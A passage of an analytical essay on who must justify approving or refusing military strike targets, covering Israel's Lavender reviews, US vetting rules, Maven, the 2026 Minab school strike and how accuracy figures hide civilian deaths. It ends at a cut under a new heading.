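The accounts of verification would also be consistent if the IDF had a strict rule and some units ignored it. The IDF implied something like this when it told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, likewise says that target profiles created with the help of software are analysed before any strike. But units ignoring a rule cannot explain everything the officers said. Abraham's sources described permission from superiors, and The Washington Post's described a formal rule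 that the military had halved. If these sources are right, the weaker checks were policy, at least for a time. The IDF denies that relying on a listing alone was ever policy. The orders that intelligence units received in October 2023 could settle whether it was.

The witness accounts also have limits. The army drafted all six of Abraham's sources after 7 October, and only one was fairly senior. Most spoke to him partly because they objected to what they had been asked to do, although B. defended the statistical approach as more trustworthy than a grieving soldier. Israel's military censor vetted the article, and Israeli law bars journalists from revealing what the censor removes. The New York Times drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Some people may have spoken to more than one outlet, so agreement between the reports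 is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were known to be separate.

Noah Sylvia, writing for RUSI, concluded that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. The most useful records would be the results of the sample check, the time analysts spent on each file, and the number of nominations they refused. A count of analysts overruled by their superiors for trusting Lavender too much would also be good evidence for the IDF.

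### Did anyone have to justify a refusal?

No source describes a duty to give written reasons for approving or refusing a target, or mentions a special form or extra signature for a refusal. This is true of the officers' accounts of the Lavender check in +972 Magazine, the investigations by The Washington Post and The New York Times, and the IDF's own description.

The male-only check gave reviewers only one ground for refusal, a woman's voice, and hearing one took no longer than hearing a man's. A reviewer who thought a man was a civilian would have had to find evidence himself, because the protocol required none. The junior officers who checked more than required apparently did this. If it took 20 minutes, a reasoned refusal took 60 times as long as a 20-second approval, though no rule required the extra time. This is an inference from how little approval required, since no officer described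 the steps of refusing a man.

Commanders also pressed for more targets. Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number each day, and B. remembered superiors shouting for more. But another of Abraham's sources said that nobody minded when an attack fell through, because 36,000 other targets were waiting. That source was talking about strikes called off to limit civilian deaths, but the remark suggests that losing a single target carried little penalty. Tal Mimran claimed that lawyers and commanders sometimes sent machine-proposed targets back, which suggests that they could refuse, but his claim doesn't show how often they did so or what they had to write.

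Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Approving each name separately would help create that appearance, even if each approval recorded only that someone had heard a man's voice.

The intelligence reports that senior commanders received did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's, so the commanders could not easily refuse a target for resting on software alone. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports knew which findings came from an algorithm.

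## What do American rules and software ask of those who approve and refuse?

No public account of the Israeli review mentions written reasons for a refusal. American rules do require them, and when the intelligence agencies vote on a target, every agency must explain its vote unless it simply agrees. But the same rules also require a lot of paperwork before the vote, so most of the work still falls on those who want the strike.

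Two Joint Chiefs of Staff instructions contain most of the detail. *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out what a target folder must contain and how agencies vote on it. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers protected places and estimates of civilian harm. Newer editions have replaced both. A training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition of the no-strike instruction. The older texts show how the Pentagon designed the process, but some deadlines and forms may have changed since.

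### Before anyone can say yes

An analyst who wants to nominate the general store must build its folder in stages. The first stage requires an identification number, a name, a code for the building's function, coordinates and a description. The second requires written statements on what the store does for the enemy, why that matters, what effect a strike should have, and which intelligence sources might be lost in a strike. The analyst must also list the sources and mark the building's boundary on an image. Later, the folder must give the function, distance and direction of any civilian building within a set radius, or state that there is none.

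Someone else then checks the folder, and the store becomes a candidate target only if the folder passes. The store is therefore protected while its folder is unfinished. This fits the Law of War Manual's presumption of civilian status, because the side that wants to strike has to produce the evidence.

Most of the headings, however, are for explaining why the store is a target. Others cover civilian harm and sources, but none is for evidence that it is an ordinary store. An analyst who knew that the crates held flour could record that in an open section for related information, but could also complete every required heading without mentioning it. The White House's 2013 rules on counterterrorism strikes were stricter on this point, because they required each profile to note contradictory reports.

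### Four ways to vote

If the commander requests vetting, the folder goes to the CIA and three other intelligence agencies. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each can vote in four ways. "Concur" needs no explanation. "Concur with comments" is for minor errors or extra information. An agency that votes "nonconcur" must give its rationale, and one that abstains must say that it lacks the expertise or intelligence to judge.

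This asymmetric procedure mildly favours approval, and for good reason. The folder already contains the case for the target, and a commander would learn little from an unexplained "no". But an unexplained "yes" is not very informative either, because it doesn't show whether the voter examined the phone records or only read the summary.

Agencies vote only on whether the folder describes the target accurately. An agency that accepts the description but is concerned about the families upstairs can ask for a restriction in its comments, but the concern itself has to wait for validation. A negative vote does not bind the commander. The commander's staff must record the validation decision but need not answer the agency's reasons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) explains that the agencies' responses are meant to clarify the risk of a strike, "not to reduce or share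 in" it.

Other reviewers also have to write more when they object. The person who checks a new folder must return a failed one with "detailed feedback" but does not have to explain a pass. An officer who restricts a target must write down the terms of the restriction, as under NATO's rules, and the reason for it.

The rules are more even once a target is on an approved list. Staff must write a justification both for adding a target and for removing it. Removal is easier in one respect, because the agencies do not vet deletions. The instruction's sample entry, dated 10 February 2012, removes a man because of his confirmed death on 16 December 2011.

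The 2018 doctrine also warns commanders that removing one "seemingly isolated" target may make a whole list ineffective. For example, if an army needs to cut all five bridges over a river, sparing one may make the other four strikes pointless. But the passage doesn't warn against adding a target by mistake, and a reviewer with doubts about the store could read it as a reason to keep quiet.

A store that fails validation comes off every target list for that plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe no list for rejected targets, although some go on the no-strike list. The decision should be in the central database, where a careful analyst could find it. But because there is no list of past refusals to check, the store could easily be nominated again for another plan.

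### When nobody answers

Agencies normally have ten working days to vote. If an agency does not reply, the commander's staff must not record an abstention. They must try to get the vote, document their efforts, record the vote as "not received" and tell whoever makes the validation decision. The target can still proceed, although the missing vote does not count as consent.

Under the vetting rules, a session should cover about 20 targets, and staff must justify submitting more or asking for a faster answer. For an expedited reply, due within 48 hours, they must explain what makes the request urgent, such as a strike expected within days. Citing "operational necessity" alone is not enough.

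An expiry rule gives the strongest protection. Each command decides how recent the intelligence on its targets must be. When the intelligence on the store gets too old, the store comes off the list, even if everyone has forgotten about it. Staff should vet and validate the store again before putting it back.

How much this protects the store depends on the cut-off, which the instruction leaves to each command. Staff should also review the target lists for standing plans at least every three years and target images at least every five, but a shop can change hands several times in five years. In a crisis, staff should recheck the relevant images as quickly as possible before operations begin.

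### Protected places

The no-strike instruction lists shops and markets as protected, in the less sensitive of its two groups. Staff can start a no-strike list by searching the central database for certain function codes, but the resulting list usually consists mainly of more sensitive places, such as hospitals and schools. Someone may therefore have to add the store by hand. A command can add it before verifying what the building is, so protecting the store requires less proof than targeting it.

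The Joint Chiefs of Staff resolve several other doubts against a strike. Staff must assume that a clinic on a military base is protected unless they confirm otherwise. If they cannot tell whether people near a target are voluntary human shields, they must still count those people in the casualty estimate. Before a command can strike a place on the no-strike list, it must record the place's new military function and take the place off the list.

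These safeguards depend on accurate records. Staff must compare the target lists with the no-strike list whenever either changes, and check every fleeting target against the no-strike list. But if an analyst has wrongly coded the store as a weapons depot and nobody has listed it as a shop, the comparison will find no conflict, because it only checks the records against each other.

The estimate of civilian harm requires more recent information. Staff first check whether someone has positively identified the target, then consider the civilians nearby. Their images should be no more than 90 days old, but a commander can extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. Intelligence may show no change on a street only because nobody has watched it.

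The analyst making this estimate may notice customers going in and out of the store. But the 2015 edition reworded the question about identification to make clear that answering it is not primarily this analyst's job. The analyst might therefore count the customers as possible casualties without asking whether the store is a weapons cache.

| Step | To approve | To refuse | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
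| Folder check | Complete the folder | Return it with detailed feedback | The store does not become a candidate |
| Agency vote | "Concur", with no reasons | "Nonconcur", with reasons | Staff report the missing vote |
| Validation | Record the decision after legal advice | Record the decision and remove the store from the plan's lists | The store remains a candidate |
| Approved list | Justify adding the store | Justify removing it | The store comes off when its intelligence expires |
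| No-strike list | Record a military function and remove the protection | Leave the entry alone | The store stays protected |

The written rules require more work to approve a target than to reject one, but most of that work falls to the analyst who builds the target folder. Once the folder is complete, a reviewer often has to write less to agree with it than to object. Software that builds the folder could remove the analyst's work without reducing what a reviewer must write to object.

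### Maven and the target folder

Maven combines several stages that doctrine treats separately. It ranks targets and also matches military units to missions, much as Uber matches drivers with passengers, according to Tech Brew. A commander looking at a target might therefore also see a suggestion of who should strike it. In March 2026 Maven ran on Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic.

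American military tests found that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software may have improved since. The tests measured whether it could tell a truck from a tree. A correctly identified truck may still belong to a civilian, so the 60 per cent figure is not the share of Maven's nominated targets that are valid.

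Tech Brew does not report whether a person or the software fills in the target folder. Software could fill in much of it under the 2016 instruction, which already directed analysts to copy a target's name, function code and other details from the central database. But only certified analysts may supply the precise coordinates for a weapon, and targeting staff must develop the statement of why a target matters. A language model could still draft that statement for an analyst to accept with a click, and the folder would look the same to a reviewer as one an analyst had spent a day writing.

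In an invented example, ten analysts each work 12 hours a day. A folder takes six hours to write by hand, so they produce 20 a day. A reviewer needs half an hour to read each folder and another hour to write the reasons for refusing one. Reading all 20 takes 10 hours.

Suppose software then fills in the folders, and an analyst spends five minutes checking each. The same ten analysts can now send on 1,440 a day, which would take 720 hours, or 60 twelve-hour shifts, to read. The army has not changed any rule, and a refusal still takes a reviewer three times as long as an approval. But when one person had to spend six hours with the evidence to write a folder, that work limited the number of nominations, and the writer might have noticed the flour.

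Some of that writing is probably a poor use of an analyst's time. Copying a function code from one screen to another does not help anyone understand a building, and software may make fewer mistakes. Software could also make refusal easier by searching for the store's opening hours or flagging that the newest image is 170 days old. An army could have it draft the case against each target as well as the case for it. If it drafts only the case for a strike, a reviewer with doubts still has to write the case against it without that help.

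Even a well-designed system could make the people who check it worse at checking. Tech Brew cites researchers who warn that operators become less able to catch a system's mistakes after it has done the analysis for long enough. An analyst who has never built a folder by hand may not know which parts usually go wrong.

### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, with about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The vetting rules recommend 20 targets per session, so the agencies would have needed 50 sessions. A session routinely takes ten working days, and 50 held one after another would have taken about two years.

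The pace doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. The agencies could have run sessions at the same time or, for banked targets, years earlier. They had up to 48 hours to return even an expedited vote, so a vote on a target that staff first identified on the day could have arrived after the strike. But commanders could have asked for faster answers or gone without vetting, which doctrine allows.

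Tech Brew reports that some experts think human oversight is shrinking to a rubber stamp, but gives no figures for how long reviewers spent on each target or how many they refused. It also applies a figure to Iran, 20 people doing the work of 2,000, that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace to an army corps in 2022. If 20 people had divided all 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked one 12-hour shift, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. But the figure of 20 comes from a different operation, and many other people may have reviewed the targets before the war.

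For a banked target, fourteen minutes could be enough to confirm from a new photograph that a missile site has not changed since a thorough review the month before, but it would be much too short to discover that a building in a five-year-old folder is now a shop. A first-day strike on a school in Minab killed at least 168 people, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

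### Wider authority to strike

In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that President Trump had let him repeal limits on raids and airstrikes outside conventional war zones. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* describes a directive that expands who American forces may target beyond the senior terrorist leaders that earlier rules focused on. Drawing on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, also reports that the administration lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and widened the categories of targets.

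Both changes make approval easier without altering the target folder. If a less senior commander can approve a strike, the file passes through fewer offices. If a target no longer has to be a leader, the reviewer loses a simple reason to refuse. An analyst could once have rejected the shopkeeper because nobody thought he was important, but would now need to doubt that he belonged to the group.

Lawyers can still object to a target. The Hill reports that deliberate strikes by US Africa Command require a review in which military lawyers ultimately determine whether the people targeted are lawful combatants. Under the 2016 instruction, lawyers only make a recommendation to the officer who validates the target. Either Africa Command has a stricter rule, or The Hill's summary overstates what the command's lawyers decide.

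Hegseth also fired three military lawyers, calling them "roadblocks" to the president's orders. The firings may have made refusing a target feel riskier, even though they didn't add a form or signature to the process. In the earlier model, this added risk leads a reviewer to approve more doubtful targets. There is no public evidence that any lawyer changed their advice because of the firings.

Hegseth says he wants a more lethal military, which he argues will deter enemies and, if it has to fight, defeat them and bring troops home quickly. This argument supports faster approval more strongly for a fleeting target than for the store.

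### Cuts to the civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon launched its civilian-harm programme in 2022 to improve planning before attacks and the response afterwards. Allam says its methods included live maps of where civilians were and detailed analysis of the risks to them. In the case of the store, a reviewer could have learned from these who lived upstairs and when customers came. Without that help, a reviewer with doubts has to look into them alone.

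The programme's main centre opened in 2023 and had 40 staff in January 2025. By the end of that year it had nine, according to The Intercept. Before the cuts, it had given basic training to 212 people from military commands and other agencies. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. That is plausible, but the centre had little time to show results before the cuts, and some of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the programme. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments and was among those forced out, told The Intercept that the Pentagon kept a remnant so that it could claim to follow the law.

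The Pentagon has kept the basic estimate of civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus from August 2026 includes a five-day course for the analysts who make these estimates, with 12 hours of practical exercises. But even trained analysts need current information about the people near a target, and gathering that information was part of the programme's work.

The AI assistant the centre has been developing for harm assessments could help nine people read more reports. It could not replace the discarded records of earlier mistakes, such as a strike on a shop whose crates had looked suspicious from the air. If it relied on the same databases as the targeting software, it might repeat the same errors.

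Rose and Allam reported that American forces had killed hundreds of civilians between the cuts and August 2026. If the backlash leads the Pentagon to restore part of the programme, new staff would help reviewers most by supplying information before a strike. If they only investigated afterwards, a reviewer with doubts about the store would still have to argue for refusal without their help.

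## Who must show that a listed target is invalid, before the strike and after it?

An analyst who doubts a target has an even harder task if it has been on file for years. Adding it took a folder and several reviewers, but keeping it on file takes little work, at least until its intelligence reaches whatever age limit the command has set. To remove it, someone has to write a justification supported by evidence.

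The database entry can then reverse the legal presumption that the store is civilian until enough information shows otherwise. Because the entry is itself information, a reviewer who sees the store listed as a weapons cache may assume that somebody has already overcome the presumption, and look for signs that the entry is wrong. If the reviewer finds none, perhaps because nobody has photographed the street since the store was listed, the entry stands, and the army treats the store as military until someone shows that it is civilian.

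Relying on earlier work is sensible up to a point, because a naval base rarely changes use overnight and no staff could prove thousands of targets afresh every morning. But errors accumulate as buildings change use. If every entry is right when written and 2 per cent of the listed buildings pass into civilian use each year, only about 82 per cent of the entries (0.98¹⁰) are still right after ten years. After a little over five years, more than a tenth are wrong even though the files haven't changed, which is enough for the reviewer in the earlier model to refuse them.

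Checking an entry again helps only if the check uses new information. If five reviewers confirm the store from the same old photograph, the fifth has no more evidence than the first, but a sixth could easily mistake the five approvals for additional evidence.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in south-eastern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from video, satellite images and interviews, some of them with people in contact with the victims' families. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff telephoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father took his ten-year-old son away and drove to a supermarket, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

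The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base, which belongs to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A fence went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that watchtowers near the building were gone, that it had three public entrances, and that a sports field had been painted on the asphalt and the walls painted blue and pink. A Washington Post investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Exactly when the school opened is unclear, but Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that it was easy to find online.

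The United States did not update its targeting record when the building became a school. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the Pentagon's official targeting database. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's coding still labelled the school as a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there then used the old data to produce the strike coordinates. CNN's sources gave the same explanation in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, though some of them may also have been the Times's sources.

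Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators were still trying to find out why nobody had done so. The DIA had also paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, so its records for naval sites may have been among the more neglected.

The people who developed the target did not know that it was a school, and none of the reported findings describe a decision to strike a school because fighters were using it. Hegseth alleged in March that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks. The legal analysis would be different if fighters had been firing from this one.

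### How many people died?

Most accounts of the strike include the number 168, but they use it to count different groups. AP reports that Iranian state media first put the death toll at about 150 and then at 168, counting everyone. CNN, citing Iranian state media, reports that 168 children and 14 adults died, a total of 182. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died.

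The best-supported count comes from Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties. Its researchers spent months identifying 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars estimates that between 157 and 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. Even if all 11 of the possible unnamed dead were children, the number of children killed would be 134, well short of 168.

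This count could still be incomplete. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, most foreign journalists could not enter the country, and families were afraid to talk. In *US school attack findings show need for reform* (2026), Human Rights Watch also relied on lists of names and could match some of them with the labels on body bags and caskets.

### The warnings in the database

In July 2026, CNN reported that senior American commanders had bypassed warnings in the database that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of CNN's sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency", rushing to provide targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike on the school. CNN's sources are anonymous, and its reports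 do not name the commanders.

Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) gives more detail from CNN's first report on the warnings. Analysts had thousands of entries to update before the war and could not finish. They started with moving targets that American forces expected to strike first and places that threatened those forces. Fixed sites came later, and the analysts did not get to the entry for the base beside the school, which had information more than ten years old. A target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, so the outdated entry needed that approval too.

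Commanders had some reason to discount the warnings. If thousands of entries carry one, a commander learns very little from it about any particular building, and holding back every old target on the first day of a war would have given Iran time to fire missiles or move them. But that argument against delay applies to launchers and other mobile targets. The analysts left the naval site until later because it was fixed, and for the same reason the strike on it could probably have waited until somebody had looked at a new photograph. A photograph from December 2025 showed dozens of children playing in the schoolyard.

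### One analyst's note

An American official told AP that an intelligence analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not become well enough known across the agencies and military staffs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, explains that the analyst made the note in 2019 in a tool with no link to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but never updated its record.

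In *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes*, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" despite the analyst's concerns. Kaine also wrote that American intelligence had warned that the school should come off the list, which goes further than AP's official did. If the note never reached the people who kept the list, they had no chance to consider the analyst's doubts. The commanders who bypassed the database warnings did have a caution to consider, but it was only a general one about old intelligence.

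The no-strike list could have caught the mistake, but Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Michigan Public reports that Hegseth had made a 90 per cent cut to the teams that help compile such lists.

### What would the analyst have had to prove, and to whom?

The analyst probably had enough evidence to convince a sceptic, since a painted sports field is hard to explain on a naval base and a school website is even harder to explain. The difficulty was finding someone who had to listen. An analyst who was right about the building could still fail to reach the DIA, which kept the database, Central Command's staff, who developed the targets, or the senior officer who approved them.

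American vetting rules let an intelligence agency vote against a target and give its reasons, but only after someone has asked for a vote. An analyst who notices at any other time that part of a base has become a school may have nothing to vote on. In a letter sent five months after the strike, Senator Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures exist for reporting concerns about a target and for reviewing the target once someone has raised them.

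If the note had reached the commander, the analyst would have had to show that the building was a school. As far as CNN's reporting shows, the commander could set the warnings aside with a senior officer's approval, without having to show that the building was still part of a base. The Law of War Manual's presumption should have put the burden of proof on the commander, because information more than ten years old about a building with a fence and its own entrances leaves a good deal of doubt.

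A rule that any analyst's note removes a target would have problems too, because analysts make mistakes and an enemy could paint a sports field on the roof of a barracks. A weaker rule could require someone to look again before a strike whenever there is such a note, and to write down what they saw. This would have taken the military one recent photograph and a few minutes of an analyst's time.

### Did software cause the strike?

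A machine error and a stale record can lead to the same strike, but they are different faults. A machine error occurs when software produces a wrong result from correct data, for instance by classifying a row of desks in a school as crates of weapons. With a stale record, the software may work as intended but use information that is no longer true. One way to tell them apart is to correct the record and run the software again. If it still nominates the school, the software is at fault.

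Outsiders cannot run that test on the Minab target, but most of the public evidence points to an outdated record. The label "military" came from the DIA's database, and no published account shows that an algorithm put it there. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. The newspaper also reported that Claude, the language model used with Maven, helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

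Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further and blames the analysts who compile target lists, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. It argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in much more information. That is possible but unproven. In the American tests from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly less often than human analysts did, so it might also have missed the sports field.

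By September, Bloomberg had reported on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the causes the inquiry found: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline mentions only the last. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian news site's summary of the same findings, identifies the AI system as Maven. Neither account establishes how much weight the investigators gave each cause.

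The September findings are compatible with what officials said in March, because people can rely too much on software that is working properly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. If Maven drew on the DIA's entry for the school, it could have placed an old mistake in a well-organised list, where the school would have looked much like a target that someone had checked that week. Maven could also have made the mistake more dangerous by helping commanders get through 1,000 targets in a day. A slower campaign might have reached the school a week later, after somebody had looked at the entry.

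The official records were still in a system from the 1980s, the Modernized Integrated Database, which relies on people typing in updates. Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, is years behind schedule. GAO's *Defense Intelligence*, a report by the auditors who work for Congress, had already listed technical and operational risks to the project. According to Harici, both systems indicated that the information needed updating.

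Some targeting experts hope that more AI would help. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. In the Minab case, such software might have done the analyst's work automatically and put the result where target developers would see it. But the database already produced warnings on old targets, and commanders set them aside. A flag that read "this may be a school" would be much harder to dismiss than one about the age of the file, though someone would still need the time and authority to act on it.

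### The embassy in Belgrade

The United States made a comparable mistake without this software in 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo. The CIA gave the military a target in Belgrade that it believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. The New York Times attributes the error to old maps and poor work by the CIA. Military planners ordered the strike because they assumed the CIA had verified the site.

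George Tenet, then the agency's director, told a congressional committee that same year that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work but had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin". Twenty-seven years later, Central Command's officers accepted the DIA's label for the school in much the same way. In each case, an agency had told the military what the building was, so the military did not try to find out for itself.

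The two mistakes would need somewhat different remedies. The record for the school had once been right, so a rule that required someone to check a new photograph would probably have saved the school. The embassy had never been the arms agency's headquarters, but from above it might have looked like a plausible office building, and a new photograph could have reassured everyone. To catch that mistake, somebody would have had to check how the CIA had worked out the address.

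### Who had to prove what happened?

After a strike, the burden of showing that a target was invalid falls largely on people outside the military, who have less access to the evidence. Cohen reports that within a week of the strike at Minab, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had indicated that the United States hit the school. In late June, President Trump was still telling reporters, "I don't think it was us."

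A third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. One of CNN's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". An American official said instead that an independent inquiry had replaced the third stage, and that it needed more time after the investigators reported in April because the failures went back years. That could explain the delay, but it explains less well why Central Command limited access to the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers when commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the interviews to avoid another mistake.

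DIA analysts had also recently seen what could follow an unwelcome finding. In 2025 the agency reviewed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without being asked. Its assessment undercut Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the country's capabilities and angered the White House. The DIA director, General Jeffrey Kruse, was later dismissed under Hegseth. CNN does not report that this stopped anyone from reviewing the school strike.

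The Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility for an American missile strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. In the Minab case, lawmakers were still demanding the Pentagon's findings in July 2026, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Meanwhile, journalists and researchers used videos and satellite images to make the public case that the Minab missile was American.

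### How armies classify the dead

Nobody could plausibly count the children of Minab as fighters, but adult men are easier to misclassify. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men killed in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence showed after their deaths that they were innocent. The White House said the following year that it did not treat every such man near a target as a combatant. If officials did count the dead this way, they reversed the legal presumption for men who could no longer object.

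The Pentagon applies a more moderate test to claims of civilian harm, accepting a claim when it finds it more likely than not that American forces harmed civilians. A criminal court would require far stronger proof, but this standard still changes who benefits from doubt. If the evidence gives a man a 40 per cent chance of being a civilian, that is a serious reason not to strike him, but it is too weak to support a claim after the strike that he was a civilian. If ten men with the same evidence were killed, about four would have been civilians, but the Pentagon would officially count none.

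Unlike a guilty verdict, accepting a claim doesn't punish anyone. It corrects the record and may lead to an apology or a payment. An army might reasonably want solid proof before paying compensation, since people can lie and armed groups have reasons to pass off dead fighters as civilians. But it could keep that standard for payments and still count unproven cases separately as "unknown".

### Barakat's claim

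In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer called Barakat was on his way home from work at an olive press with two friends. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by Airwars with The Intercept, most American surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

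The American military rejected Barakat's claim. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

Barakat could say who he was, where he had been working and what he had been doing in the car (eating pumpkin seeds, he told NPR). But he could not produce the military's footage or find out why the commander had thought the vehicle dangerous. He also could not easily argue that a machine's detection had misled the commander, because he had no way of knowing that Maven was involved. Its part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

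The software may have worked correctly in a narrow sense, because it detected a vehicle that was there. Someone then had to decide whether the people in it were a threat, which is a different task. A test of Maven's ability to find vehicles would count Barisha as a success, even if everyone in the vehicle was a civilian.

### How mistakes disappear from accuracy figures

To measure how often its targeting is right, an army has to decide how to count strikes whose results it cannot establish. In an invented example, an army carries out 200 strikes on people nominated by software, hitting a fighter in 160 and a civilian in 40. Afterwards, it can confirm 120 of the fighters, and survivors can prove only 4 of the civilian cases. In the other 76 strikes, the army doesn't know whether it hit a fighter or a civilian.

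| How the army treats the 76 unknown cases | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counts them as fighters | 98% |
| Leaves them out | 97% |
| Counts them as civilians | 60% |
| True figure | 80% |

Leaving out the unknown cases inflates the accuracy figure almost as much as counting them all as fighters, because this army can confirm a fighter much more easily than a survivor can prove a mistake. Counting them all as civilians makes the figure too low. The army could honestly report only that its accuracy was between 60 and 98 per cent. That range is not much use to a commander deciding whether to trust the software, but it is less misleading than reporting 98 per cent.

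Measured accuracy can also fall when an army improves its investigations. If it hired more investigators and they proved 20 of the civilian cases instead of 4, the figure in the table's top row would drop from 98 to 90 per cent, even though the software and the strikes had not changed. An official looking only at the figures might conclude that the software had got worse, or that the investigators were the problem.

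The error could spread if engineers used these results to train the software. A farm labourer recorded as a fighter would become an example of a fighter, and the next version might give a slightly higher score to the next man driving home from an olive press. There is no public evidence that the American military trains Maven on the results of its strikes, but this would be worth checking before anyone relied on an accuracy figure from the battlefield.

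### Somalia after Maven arrived

If measured accuracy is unreliable, another approach is to count civilian casualties before and after an army starts using the software. Shabibi's investigation covers Somalia, where American forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes for more than a decade, mostly against the armed group Al Shabaab. Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Its developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

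The investigation found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced Maven. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version published by The Intercept, concludes that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

That result weakens confident claims that AI protects civilians, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the additional harm. The White House also replaced its rules on counterterrorism strikes in 2017, and looser rules could lead to more deaths with or without software. Total deaths can also rise because there are more strikes, even if each one kills fewer civilians on average. If a force goes from 10 strikes a year with one civilian death per strike to 30 strikes with one death for every two strikes, deaths rise from 10 to 15. Maven could have caused both changes by making individual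 strikes more precise and making it easier to carry out more of them.

Researchers would get better evidence by comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that drew on its algorithms is still classified, and for Somalia outsiders would need a strike-by-strike list, which the Pentagon could publish. Researchers would still have to decide whose count of civilian deaths to use, since the official count for Barisha presumably leaves out Barakat's two friends.

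## Does making refusal costlier change what reviewers decide?

Experiments are better evidence than death counts of why reviewers approve strikes, because researchers can give two groups similar cases and change only the procedure. Doctors prescribed unnecessary antibiotics less often when a prompt asked them to justify the prescription in writing. Judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions to fit a new recommendation, although they could override it with a few spoken words. But neither group was choosing targets. Military cadets did identify targets in one experiment, but nobody asked them to write down a reason. The effect of requiring written reasons from an analyst who doubts a nominated target therefore has to be inferred from other kinds of work.

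### Cadets identifying aircraft

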